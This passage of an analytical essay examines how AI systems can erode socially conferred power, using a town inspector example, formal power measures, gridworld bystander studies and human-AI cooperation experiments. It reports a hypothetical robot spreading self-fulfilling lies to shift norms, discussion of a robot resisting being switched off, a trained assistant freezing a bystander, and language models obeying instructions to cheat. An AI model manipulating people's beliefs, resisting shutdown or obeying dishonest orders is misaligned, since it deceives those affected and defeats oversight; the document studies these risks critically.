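Empowerment gives a similar result if the later state is just whether the shop is open. The inspector's empowerment is 0.32 bits while the bank requires the stamp. It falls to zero when the bank accepts the score, because her actions then no longer affect whether the shop is open. The baker's empowerment rises from 0.32 to 0.76 bits.

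So both measures can register a loss of socially conferred power, although no rule has changed and the inspector can physically do everything she could do before. This is because the calculation includes how the bank and the landlords behave. The weakness of both measures is that someone has to specify that behaviour.

### What the robot has to know

Small changes in the set-up reduce the inspector's loss or hide it completely. All the figures in this table are for her, in bits.

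| How the robot measures her power | Bank requires the stamp | Bank accepts the AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Goals about the shop, up-to-date behaviour model | 0.32 | −0.99 |
| Goals about the shop, old behaviour model | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Goals about the town's register of inspected shops | 1 | 1 |
| Every combination of register and shop as a goal | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Empowerment over the shop | 0.32 | 0 |
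| Empowerment over the shop and the register | 1 | 1 |

The robot calculates power from a model of human behaviour rather than observing it directly. If every landlord in that model still asks for the certificate, the result will be the same as before the shift. The robot will also underestimate the baker's power, at 0.32 bits instead of 0.86, and may spend time helping him get a stamp he no longer needs.

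Heitzig and Potham (2025) have the robot assume that each person holds fixed beliefs about what other people will do and sometimes acts out of habit. They note that both the beliefs and the habits reflect social norms. An engineer could re-estimate both as the landlords change, and in the 2026 version observations of people feed back into the robot's models. But this updating is separate from the power calculation, and when it falls behind, the power figures look no worse than before. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) likewise note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that their results hold for real people only as far as the model of them is accurate.

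Even regular updates to the robot's model may come too late. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to publish its safety scores, and its model changes only after people have changed. On the day of the decision, every landlord in the model still asks for certificates, so publishing doesn't appear to reduce the inspector's power. Two years later, the updated model puts her power at −0.99. But by then the landlords have lost the habit of asking, and withdrawing the scores would not bring it back. Her power is about as low whatever the robot does next, so her loss no longer counts against any of its options. The robot therefore never faces a choice that it calculates would take power from her.

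To avoid this, the model has to predict how the landlords will respond to the scores. Heitzig and Potham's behaviour model allows for this because it includes how people adapt to what the robot has done so far, though it doesn't assume that they know what the robot plans to do. It is unclear whether anyone can build such a model for a town full of landlords, and the experiment with the key and the door did not include one.

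The choice of goals matters as much as the model. Suppose the two possible goals are that the town's register lists the shop as inspected and that it does not. The inspector can bring about either one for certain, so she has one bit both before and after the bank starts ignoring the register. Even a perfect model of the bank would not change this result, because the bank's behaviour does not affect these goals. Choosing such goals would be an easy mistake, because an AI system in a town hall would have data on an official register.

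Heitzig and Potham's suggestion of treating every possible state as a goal helps, but it makes the measured loss smaller. With two possible entries in the register and two possible states of the shop, there are four goals, and the inspector's measured power falls from 0.58 bits to 0.01. Her loss is 0.57 bits instead of 1.31 because a choice about a line in the register now has the same weight as a choice about whether a bakery exists. In a realistic model with thousands of such lines, the loss could be hard to detect.

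Empowerment is a worse measure here. If the later state includes the register, anyone who reads it can always tell whether she stamped, so she has one bit of empowerment both before and after the shift. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general result of this sort with an artificial example. A robot can let a person flip one of seven switches at each of three steps, or let her pursue any of four goals, but not both. None of the switches affects her goals. With the switches, she has 9 bits of empowerment but can reach no goal, while with the goals she has about 3.7 bits and can reach every one. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the switches. Similarly, a council could raise the inspector's empowerment far above what it was when her stamp counted by giving her a new computer system with many settings.

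That example was built to make the measures diverge. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared rankings of 50,000 randomly generated situations without useless switches, using empowerment and a quantity that rises with goal-attainment power. The rankings were similar but far from identical, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

### Trading the inspector for other people

A robot that registers the inspector's loss may still go ahead, but not if it counts only her and the baker. In the formula for everyone's combined power, with $\xi$ at 1, a person with $I$ bits adds $2^{-I}$ to a sum that the robot tries to keep small. While the bank requires the stamp, the inspector and the baker add 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6. With the score, the inspector adds 1.98 and the baker adds 0.55, for a total of 2.53. Their combined power falls from −0.68 to −1.34 bits, so a robot that counts only these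 two would leave the stamp alone.

But the inspector's term rises by 1.18 and the baker's falls by about 0.25, so five people who each gain as much as the baker would outweigh the inspector's loss. Suppose the score also lets four market traders, whose stalls no inspector ever covered, get loans, and each gains exactly what the baker gains. The total is then lower with the score than without it, so the robot has a reason to bring about the shift even though it has correctly registered it as a loss for the inspector. If the undecided present counts as a goal, three such people are enough.

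The traders have to be people outside the inspector's district, because her power, measured in bits, adds up over separate decisions. If she oversees five bakeries and loses her say over all of them, her term rises from about 0.33 to about 30, and no number of bakers' gains can offset it. But if the undecided present counts as a goal, as it does in Heitzig and Potham's version, nobody's power can fall below zero, so her term can never exceed 1 and eleven bakeries are enough to outweigh it. Whether the robot protects or sacrifices the power of a gatekeeper with many applicants therefore depends on a modelling decision that few people would recognise as political.

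Something similar happens when another gatekeeper replaces the inspector. Suppose the owner of the software firm can now pass or fail any application as he likes. Before the shift, the shop opened one time in four whatever he did, which gave him −0.68 bits. Afterwards he has the inspector's old 0.32 bits and she has his −0.68. The baker's power doesn't change, so the total is the same as before. This follows from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call anonymity, under which the total depends on how much power people have, regardless of who they are. The axiom is a reasonable way to treat people equally, but it makes a robot with this objective indifferent between an inspector whom the town appointed and can dismiss, and a businessman abroad whom nobody in the town has met.

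The formula also does not separately measure what is most distinctive about a gatekeeper, her power over other people's power. Before the shift, the baker had one bit of power if the inspector stamped his certificate, because he could choose whether to open his shop, and zero bits if she refused, because he had to keep it shut. After the shift, her decision no longer affects his power. A measure of how much her decision changes his power would fall from one bit to zero and register her loss. Heitzig and Potham say that they did not investigate people's capability to influence other people's power. They think that studying it will take both game theory and empirical work on how people reason.

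### Following norms and changing them

Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot with their objective would usually follow social norms, though they offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis. They reason that most people expect most others to follow a norm, and can plan better because of it. If the robot's model of people is correct, it can predict that breaking the norm would upset those plans and reduce people's power, so it would follow the norm. For example, a robot that advises the bank would keep recommending the certificate as long as bakers, expecting the bank to ask for it, book their inspections months ahead. Heitzig and Potham add that a simple robot that maximised empowerment would ignore norms.

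The argument covers only norms that generally help people attain their goals. The certificate helps bakers plan, but it also gives one official a veto over them, and the robot has to weigh the benefit against the veto. In the example above, it would keep the norm when acting for one inspector and one baker, but drop it when acting for four market traders as well. The robot's respect for a norm is therefore conditional, like the landlords'. But a landlord follows a norm because he believes that others follow it and expect him to, whereas the robot follows it because doing so gives a lower sum.

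The same objective can give the robot a reason to mislead people about one another. Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot might create false beliefs about how others will behave where true beliefs would leave people less able to attain their goals. This could happen when everyone would be better off cooperating, but nobody does because each person expects the others not to. For example, the shopkeepers in a street might all benefit from a night watch, and each would join if they thought most of the others had, but nobody has joined yet. The robot tells each of them that most of the others have signed up, so they join within the week and make the claim true.

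A robot could shift the inspector's power in the same way, just by telling each landlord that the others have stopped asking for certificates. It would not need access to the register or a change in the law, and every landlord would still be free to ask for one.

Heitzig and Potham are unwilling to condemn such manipulation, or a robot's resistance to being switched off, because both occur only where people gain power overall. That seems too generous, since the formula counts what people attain but not whether they would have agreed to the method. The shopkeepers might reasonably object to being lied to even if they like the night watch. As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the difference between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts.

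The penalty should work against lies that stay false, but much less well against self-fulfilling ones. Once each landlord believes that the others have stopped asking, they all stop, as the robot's model predicts. Belief and prediction then agree, so there is nothing to penalise, except perhaps for a short period at the start. Unfortunately, norms consist largely of self-fulfilling beliefs. Heitzig and Potham recognise the wider problem that a prediction can influence what it predicts. They mention counterfactual questions as a possible answer, which roughly means that the model would predict what people would do if they never heard the prediction.

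### Bystanders in a grid

The inspector lost her influence because an AI system she did not use helped a bank and a baker. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies people in this position, whom it calls bystanders, and is the largest test so far of what happens to them.

Its test suite, Disempower-Grid, generates random five-by-five gridworlds, each with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that learns to help the user. The user and the bystander walk to goal squares and get a new goal when they arrive. The assistant can move the boxes that block the way. The researchers estimated the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead at every moment of an episode and added up the estimates. They counted her as disempowered if the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

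The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and the assistants were trained with two objectives. Each figure is the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
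| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap in the last row is the most interesting result, because the layouts were the same for both objectives. The researchers think an assistant serving one inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop them. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment has less reason to freeze her, because the empowerment calculation already assumes that she wanders about. Greater ability did not by itself make an assistant more harmful.

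Some of the losses had mundane causes. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and, because it couldn't pull them back, stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed to go there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed her. The percentages therefore combine harm done to bystanders with failures to help them, and a different baseline could produce quite different numbers.

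The researchers also tried a joint objective, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 separate layouts. An assistant working only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs significantly less often. The sum weighted the two people equally, though according to the paper there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

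The main limitation for studying expectations is that the bystanders never adapt. Even after the assistant has blocked them fifty times, they plan a path to their goal in the same way. The users don't adapt to the bystanders either. The paper acknowledges that real people might respond to repeated disempowerment, and it lists adaptive bystanders as future work.

The way the researchers estimated empowerment is another obstacle. To find out how much influence a figure has, their program tries each of the figure's possible first moves and has everyone else move at random. Suppose the user has always waited for the bystander to go first through a narrow corridor, and the assistant's behaviour leads the user to stop waiting. The bystander has lost something very like socially conferred power, but her estimated empowerment on any given square is the same, because the program has the user move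 at random in both cases. Her estimate could change only indirectly, if she ended up on different squares.

Still, the paper argues that measures based on which states can be reached may miss a person's loss of influence, because a state can remain reachable even if somebody else now brings it about. In the inspector's case, the town still has open and closed shops, but the inspector no longer has any part in deciding which are which.

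### Ability and institutional power on separate lists

Marino and colleagues approach this from law and system design. Their October 2026 model tracks what agents are able to do separately from what they have the power to do, in order to find where the two differ. It doesn't quantify anyone's power.

A Petri net represents ability. It is a diagram in which tokens stand for resources or conditions, and each action uses up some tokens and may produce others. An agent is able to perform an action if the action is assigned to it and the necessary tokens are there. A separate list shows who currently has which institutional powers and duties, and fixed rules add or remove entries when certain actions happen.

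In one example, an owner leaves goods with a broker. When the owner tells the broker to sell them, a rule updates the broker's entries to include a duty to sell. If a creditor then has the broker declared bankrupt, another rule removes the broker's power to sell and gives the creditor the power to seize the goods. The sale uses up the token for the goods.

Depending on the order of events, the broker can end up with a power but no goods, goods but no power, or a duty he can't carry out. The last happens if the creditor seizes the goods after the owner has given the instruction. All of this can happen without anyone misbehaving, and a designer can find every case in advance by checking each reachable combination of tokens and list entries.

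Marino and colleagues call a situation aligned if every power and duty is one its holder may still get a chance to act on, and every agent has the power to take each action it is able to take. They prove that changing the rules never changes what agents are able to do. If a power remains after the goods are sold, a designer can add a rule that ends the power at the sale. But no rule can deal with a bankrupt broker who still has the goods in his storeroom. The designer has to take away his ability to get to them, for example by changing the lock.

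The proof implies that an AI system with a capability-based objective would miss even a formal change of authority if it counted only physical abilities. If a council abolished the inspector's right to certify shops, she could still press a stamp onto paper. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem because it also includes how other people respond.

Even the model that was made to separate power from ability does not register the inspector's loss. After the bank switches to the AI score, she still has the power to certify shops and is still able to do it. Both tests therefore give the same results as before, and the situation still counts as aligned. Her loss is in what the bank and the landlords do with a valid certificate, which is on neither list. Marino and colleagues also say that their model does not determine whether an act without the necessary power takes effect anyway, for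 example whether a customer who buys from the bankrupt broker owns the goods. Such questions often depend on what other people accept.

A designer could add the missing part to the net as a token for the bank's practice of asking for certificates, and make a loan depend on a certificate for as long as that token is there. When the bank changes its practice, the token disappears, and anyone comparing the two nets can see that the stamp no longer leads to a loan. But someone would have to think of this practice beforehand, along with every other practice that might change. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues) examines several measures of an agent's relative power in workflows drawn as Petri nets, which might be a way to quantify such a comparison.

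### Possible repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to include norms in the state of the world, so that the robot's model covers how many landlords ask for certificates and how its own actions change that number. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) includes one person's reliance on AI advice in the state in this way. It proves in a simple model that a limit checked only at deployment cannot rule out a large loss of control later.

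This makes the calculation much bigger. Twenty landlords who each ask or don't ask for the certificate give about a million combinations, even before the model includes what each believes about the others. Recording only how many ask reduces these to 21 but leaves out who follows whom, which can determine the outcome. Suppose one landlord stops asking as soon as the bank does, a second stops once one other landlord has, a third once two have, and so on. All twenty will stop, and the inspector will lose all her power over leases. But if the second landlord waits for two others, only the first will stop, and she will keep nearly all of it. The second landlord may not know himself how many others he would wait for.

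A worse drawback is that a robot able to predict what would make the landlords change their practice can use that prediction to make them change it. Improving its model of expectations makes the robot better at protecting the inspector, but also at manipulating her town.

Designers could instead write the norms down in a form that software can check. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes eFLINT, a programming language for laws, contracts and other norms. eFLINT represents ability, permission and institutional power separately, because each can exist without the others. For example, an employee whose boss has forbidden her to sign a purchase agreement may still bind the firm if she signs it. The paper draws on 11 software systems that use the language and describes several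 difficulties. People interpret the same norm differently, laws and their interpretations keep changing, and the work takes both legal and software expertise. These difficulties arise even with norms that somebody has already put into words. The expectation that landlords ask for the inspector's certificate was never written down, so there would be no text to amend when they stopped asking.

Neither of these repairs stops the robot from reducing the inspector's power in exchange for gains to five other people. Raising $\xi$ makes that trade harder, since it would take ten people who gain as much as the baker with $\xi$ at 2, and 22 with $\xi$ at 3. A designer could also forbid the robot to reduce anyone's power at all. Heitzig and Potham consider using their measure to limit a robot that pursues some other goal, but their limit would apply to combined power, not to each person's, and they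 warn that some such limits may be impossible to satisfy. A strict limit for each person would also protect an inspector who takes bribes, because the robot would have to leave her veto in place even if it were the only machine able to help the baker she has turned away for years.

A more modest repair is to leave the robot's objective alone and monitor what happens to people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a quantity for this that needs only two statistics from the records of a system in use:

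$$d=p\,(\log_2 p-\log_2 q)+(1-p)\,\bigl(\log_2(1-p)-\log_2(1-q)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is how often a person achieves her goal, and $q$ is how often she would achieve it by chance. They prove that $d$ is a lower bound on what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching what happens.

Suppose the inspector wants the shop open in half of cases and shut in the other half. While the bank requires the stamp, she gets her way in 75 per cent of cases. Chance would give her 50 per cent, so $d$ is about 0.19 bits. Once the bank accepts the score, she gets her way in 50 per cent of cases and $d$ is zero. The town could notice this drop without modelling the bank or knowing that a norm had changed. It would have to look at $p$ as well as $d$, because $d$ would also be 0.19 if she got her way in only 25 per cent of cases. That could happen if the bank began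 to treat her approval as a bad sign.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the result depends on the quality of the records and the list of possible goals, and that they intend it as a measurement, not as something to train an AI system on. It would also show the loss only after enough cases had accumulated. The town would need to know what the inspector wanted in each case, which can't be determined from a stamp or a refusal alone. Somebody would have to ask her, and an inspector who takes bribes has good reason not to answer honestly.

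## Controlled experiments on AI and social norms

The figures for the inspector depended on assumptions about what landlords and bakers do once an AI system arrives. Experiments can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. Norms in Bicchieri's sense rest on expectations, so researchers have to measure beliefs as well as behaviour. Most experiments so far have measured only behaviour.

### One AI member in a group of four

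Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) measured both in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Their 236 participants played online in groups of three, with a computer program as the fourth player. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared account. The software multiplied the total by 1.5 and split it equally among the four. A player gets back only 0.375 of each token they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing, but if everyone contributes everything, each finishes the round with 150. The researchers told 122 participants that the fourth player was an AI and the other 114 that it was a human. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

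Mutzner and colleagues expected people to contribute less alongside an AI, but average contributions in the two conditions differed by only 0.4 tokens. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, ruled out a gap of more than 5 tokens. (They had not included this test in the plan they registered beforehand.)

Expectations were also similar with and without an AI label. After the game, the typical participant correctly guessed that the others had contributed about 41 tokens, and thought the others believed people should contribute about 46. Participants also rated how appropriate various contributions would be, and the label did not significantly affect their ratings. Finally, each played one round of a prisoner's dilemma, supposedly with someone from the same group. In this game, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting.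 Participants from groups with an AI label cooperated about as often as the rest.

This is good evidence that an AI label alone doesn't spoil cooperation in a mostly human group, but weaker evidence about how people treat an AI whose behaviour they can see. Participants saw only the group's total, and they contributed about as much with a program that never contributed as with one that always contributed everything. If they didn't react to a member who gave nothing for ten rounds, it is not surprising that they didn't react to its label. Their tokens also benefited two other people, so even someone who felt no obligation to an AI had a reason to contribute. The questions about appropriate contributions also did not separate what people owe one another from what they owe a machine.

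### Whether people reciprocate with AI partners

By contrast, many experiments with a single partner have found what researchers call a machine penalty, meaning that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. Yasseri and colleagues write that people also feel less guilty about exploiting such a partner. They describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which bots drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but lost this advantage when participants were told they were playing with bots. Mutzner and colleagues cite Makovi and colleagues (2025), who found a machine penalty in groups where participants believed that all their partners were machines. Only a combination of rewards and punishments closed the gap.

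The penalty may depend on whether people can talk to the machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British universities play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each participant played seven games, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Most participants knowingly played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without chat, they cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 per cent. Among participants who chatted before every round, those playing another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those playing the AI, though this gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

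There was no machine penalty here, but people seemed to follow a different rule with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos estimated from the sequences of choices that 40 per cent of those with a human partner played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last choice. Nobody seemed to play it against the AI. An estimated 40 per cent cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15 per cent of those with a human partner.

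These estimates are shaky. Most players on both sides cooperated nearly all the time, and a player who never meets a defection has no chance to show whether she would retaliate. The comparison between AI and human partners has other problems. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI, partly to allow for its delays, but only 40 seconds with a person, and the two groups played at different universities. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether chat removed a machine penalty or whether this game would have had none even without chat.

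The studies disagree about how much people cooperate with AI, and differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. Mutzner and colleagues hid what the AI did, Anwar and Georgalos let people talk to it, and many of the experiments that found a penalty did neither. The studies agree more about reciprocity. A person who exploits a machine she expects to cooperate is not returning like for like, and neither is a person who cooperates with it whatever it does. If this pattern holds, people may work well with AI agents without feeling the obligations that give human colleagues some influence over them. Mutzner and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their participants couldn't see what the AI had done and so had nothing to reciprocate.

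### A crowd of agents

AI agents that pose as people could also change what someone believes about other people. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) put each participant in a chat with five agents, which ran partly on scripts and partly on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The agents argued for donating to the charity Save the Children. Before and after the chat, participants chose how much of their $5 payment to donate. Some participants met agents whose profiles matched their own age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, while others met agents with different profiles.

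Among participants with similar agents, the average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, and 8 of 13 gave more than before. With dissimilar agents, it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, and 4 of 16 gave more. Participants with similar agents also reported more pressure and a stronger sense that donating was normal and expected. One wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

With only 29 participants, the study is too small to support much. In the group with similar agents, 8 of 13 people raised their donation, compared with 4 of 16 in the other group. If one fewer person in the first group had done so, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. The study had no control group without agents, so some of the increase may have come from thinking about the charity for half an hour. The agents also gave reasons for donating, and the design can't separate the effect of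 good arguments from the effect of the number of agents.

Still, the remark about "others" is striking because the others were chatbots. If people count agents when they judge what is normal, whoever runs the agents can make a practice look common at very little cost. A larger experiment could test whether people do count them by including a group that reads the same arguments without the agents, and by asking participants afterwards what they think real people do.

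### Delegating a task to a machine

Other experiments test how people behave when they hand a task to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it. About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who had to write the program's rule for each possible roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. This fell to about 50 per cent when people chose example data to train the program, and to about 15 per cent when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

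Köbis and colleagues argue that this happens because a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and a cautious person might leave the dial near the middle. But the main results held when the team analysed the size of the reported rolls, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

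The later studies examined who carries out a dishonest order. In one of them, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model, and 975 others served as the human agents. People did not request significantly more cheating from the model than from the human agent. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people on average asked a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85 per cent.

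Human agents and language models differed far more in their responses. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, even though complying earned them more. The language models complied in about 95 per cent of cases in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. A general reminder about honesty did little to stop three of the four models in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, was the most effective remedy.

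This comparison of how people and machines respond to the same kinds of order supports the worry that a manager gains power when obedient agents replace clerks. The exact figures are out of date, since the models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and current ones may refuse more or less often. The human figures may not carry over to an office either. A participant who refused lost a small bonus, while a clerk who refuses may lose her job, so real clerks might comply more than the participants did. But a clerk may also fear prosecution or have colleagues who would back her up, which could make her more likely to refuse.

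Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people who delegated to artificial agents acted more for the benefit of the group in a game where members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In the die task, people can hide a lie behind a vague instruction, whereas delegating in the group game may be a way to commit to contributing. Neither experiment measured whether people thought others would approve of what they did.

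### Cars that steer themselves

Reciprocity between people can also weaken when a machine takes over a decision they used to make together. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) paired up 300 people online. Each person drove a small robot car along a single road towards their partner's car, for ten rounds. The faster a driver reached the far end, the more money she earned, up to $1.50 a round. If neither driver gave way, they crashed. Giving way slowed a driver down, but pairs could share the lost earnings by taking turns. Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, some swerved automatically at the last moment, and some did both. Half the pairs in the main experiment could send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you".

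The table gives the share of rounds in which pairs were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering changed the incentives, which may partly explain the zeros. Suppose a driver gains 10 from a clear run and loses 4 by swerving. Without assistance, she gets 10 by going straight if the other driver swerves and nothing if he doesn't, while swerving always gets her 6. With automatic steering, two drivers who both go straight get at least 6 each, so she never does worse by going straight than by swerving. But in cars with both kinds of assistance, the automatic swerve was slower than a manual one, and drivers again did best by taking turns. Drivers who could send messages still took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, compared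 with 24.7 per cent in ordinary cars. So incentives are probably not the whole explanation, though drivers in these cars also had less reason to fear a crash.

Automatic steering worked much like a default procedure, because the car swerved whenever neither driver decided to. Drivers left the swerving to the car on 88 per cent of occasions without messages and 71 per cent with them. They earned more than drivers in any other condition, but they lost the turn-taking in which one driver gives way and expects the other to return the favour.

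In an extra experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. After it was switched off, they did not give way significantly more often than Shirado and colleagues predicted they would have with it on. The researchers take this to mean that the effect outlasts the technology. However, these pairs had automatic steering from the start and had never taken turns, so they had no turn-taking norm to lose, and five rounds without it may have been too few for one to form. A better test would let pairs develop the habit of taking turns in ordinary cars, then switch automatic steering on for a while and off again.

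In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) report a further experiment in which 120 pairs drove either physical robot cars or virtual ones. They found that physical cars encouraged drivers to communicate and reciprocate, but that automatic steering outweighed this benefit.

An AI agent that takes part in the give and take between road users can do better than one that makes it unnecessary. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 simulated encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, played by 96 people, and identified what distinguished the smooth ones, such as one side making its intention clear early and the other yielding. They built these principles into a language model. Working with human partners, it earned a total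 score nearly four times that of a baseline model and 43 per cent higher than that of pairs of people.

### How conventions form and tip among language models

Researchers have also watched conventions form and change among AI agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used groups of 24 copies of one language model. At each step, the software picked two copies at random and had each name a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, so the scoring rewarded agreement within a pair but not across the whole group. Each copy could see only its last five encounters and was not told it belonged to a group. Groups built from each of the four models tested still settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so by the fifteenth round.

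In data from one model, copies reused their first letter 99 per cent of the time if it matched and switched 97 per cent of the time if it didn't. A letter that becomes slightly more common therefore produces more matches, which makes it more common still.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single copies had no preference at the start. When the only choices were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 picked each about half the time on their first move. But a copy that had tried M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this pushed whole groups towards M, and nobody could have predicted that from a single copy's first choices.

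Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a minority could overturn a settled convention. They started with a group in full agreement and added copies committed to using the other letter. Below a certain share of committed copies, the rest of the group kept its convention, and above it everyone switched. This threshold ranged from 2 per cent (one copy in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the starting letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 that started on the weaker letter switched without any committed copies.

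For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which about 25 per cent of a group of people was enough to overturn a convention, and studies outside the laboratory with estimates from 0.3 to 40 per cent. None of these figures can simply be applied to a town with twenty landlords. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), the share needed depends on how people meet and in what groups. It may also matter who the committed few are. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) tests this with language models by placing the committed agents in the best-connected, worst-connected or random positions in a network.

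There are stronger reasons not to apply results from models to people. Unlike landlords, the copies in a group all have the same quirks. They can lose only points, have no reputation to protect and cannot punish one another. Ashery and colleagues say they are not using models as stand-ins for people, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure* warns that language models still behave inconsistently in social simulations.

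Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise the further possibility that the models learned from their training data how the task is supposed to end, since it is a version of a well-known exercise called the naming game. In that case, a group would reach agreement without a convention having emerged from its interactions. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model can recognise a game and still follow the instructions literally, and that the strength and direction of the bias vary from model to model. The second point is fairly persuasive, because having learned that the players end up agreeing would not determine which letter the models agree on. But the models could still have learned the general tendency to agree.

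This dispute matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the models to learn about people, but less to a town whose banks and landlords use AI agents to process applications. If those agents settle on accepting another kind of approval and ignoring the town inspector's, the inspector loses power whether the agents worked out the convention or reproduced it from training data. Nobody has shown this in mixed groups of people and agents, which Ashery and colleagues propose studying next.

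### What an hour of behaviour leaves out

Sessions lasted about 17 minutes on average in the public goods experiment, 28 minutes in the donation study and less than 40 minutes in Anwar and Georgalos's games. People can change their behavior in that time and may carry the change into the next task. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish this carry-over from the formation of a stable norm, which also requires shared expectations and reinforcement over many encounters.

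These experiments are even further from measuring authority. Yasseri and colleagues point out that authority and trust don't always go together. Employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting that it can give them orders. Cooperating with an AI or copying its donation doesn't show whether a participant would accept its decision on her loan application. Yasseri and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cui and Yasseri (2026), in which teams worked under managers described as human or AI and as male, female or neither. Participants judged female AI managers especially harshly when they did not receive an award. This experiment comes closer to testing authority, but it measures what people thought of the manager, not whether they could have ignored the decision.

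In all these experiments, the researchers fixed who could decide what, and the arrangement ended with the session. No participant was in the position of a bank, which can change whose decision it accepts by no longer asking for the inspector's certificate. To study the inspector's problem, researchers would have to give one participant the power to approve applications, let others lend money based on her approval, and then offer the lenders an AI score. They could ask the lenders every week whose approval they relied on and whose they thought other lenders relied on. Field experiments on job applications and records of how judges respond to algorithmic recommendations come closer to this, because the employers and judges make decisions with real consequences.

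## Court records on algorithmic recommendations

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending a decision to judges in most bail cases, but gave them no new way to tell which defendants were risky. The state's court records are therefore the closest available test of whether an expectation of compliance can change official decisions by itself. The recommendations were based on a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, which is far simpler than an AI agent.

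After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial or must first post money as bail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes how a Kentucky judge set Keith White's bail at $7,500 in 2018. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

### Advice without new information

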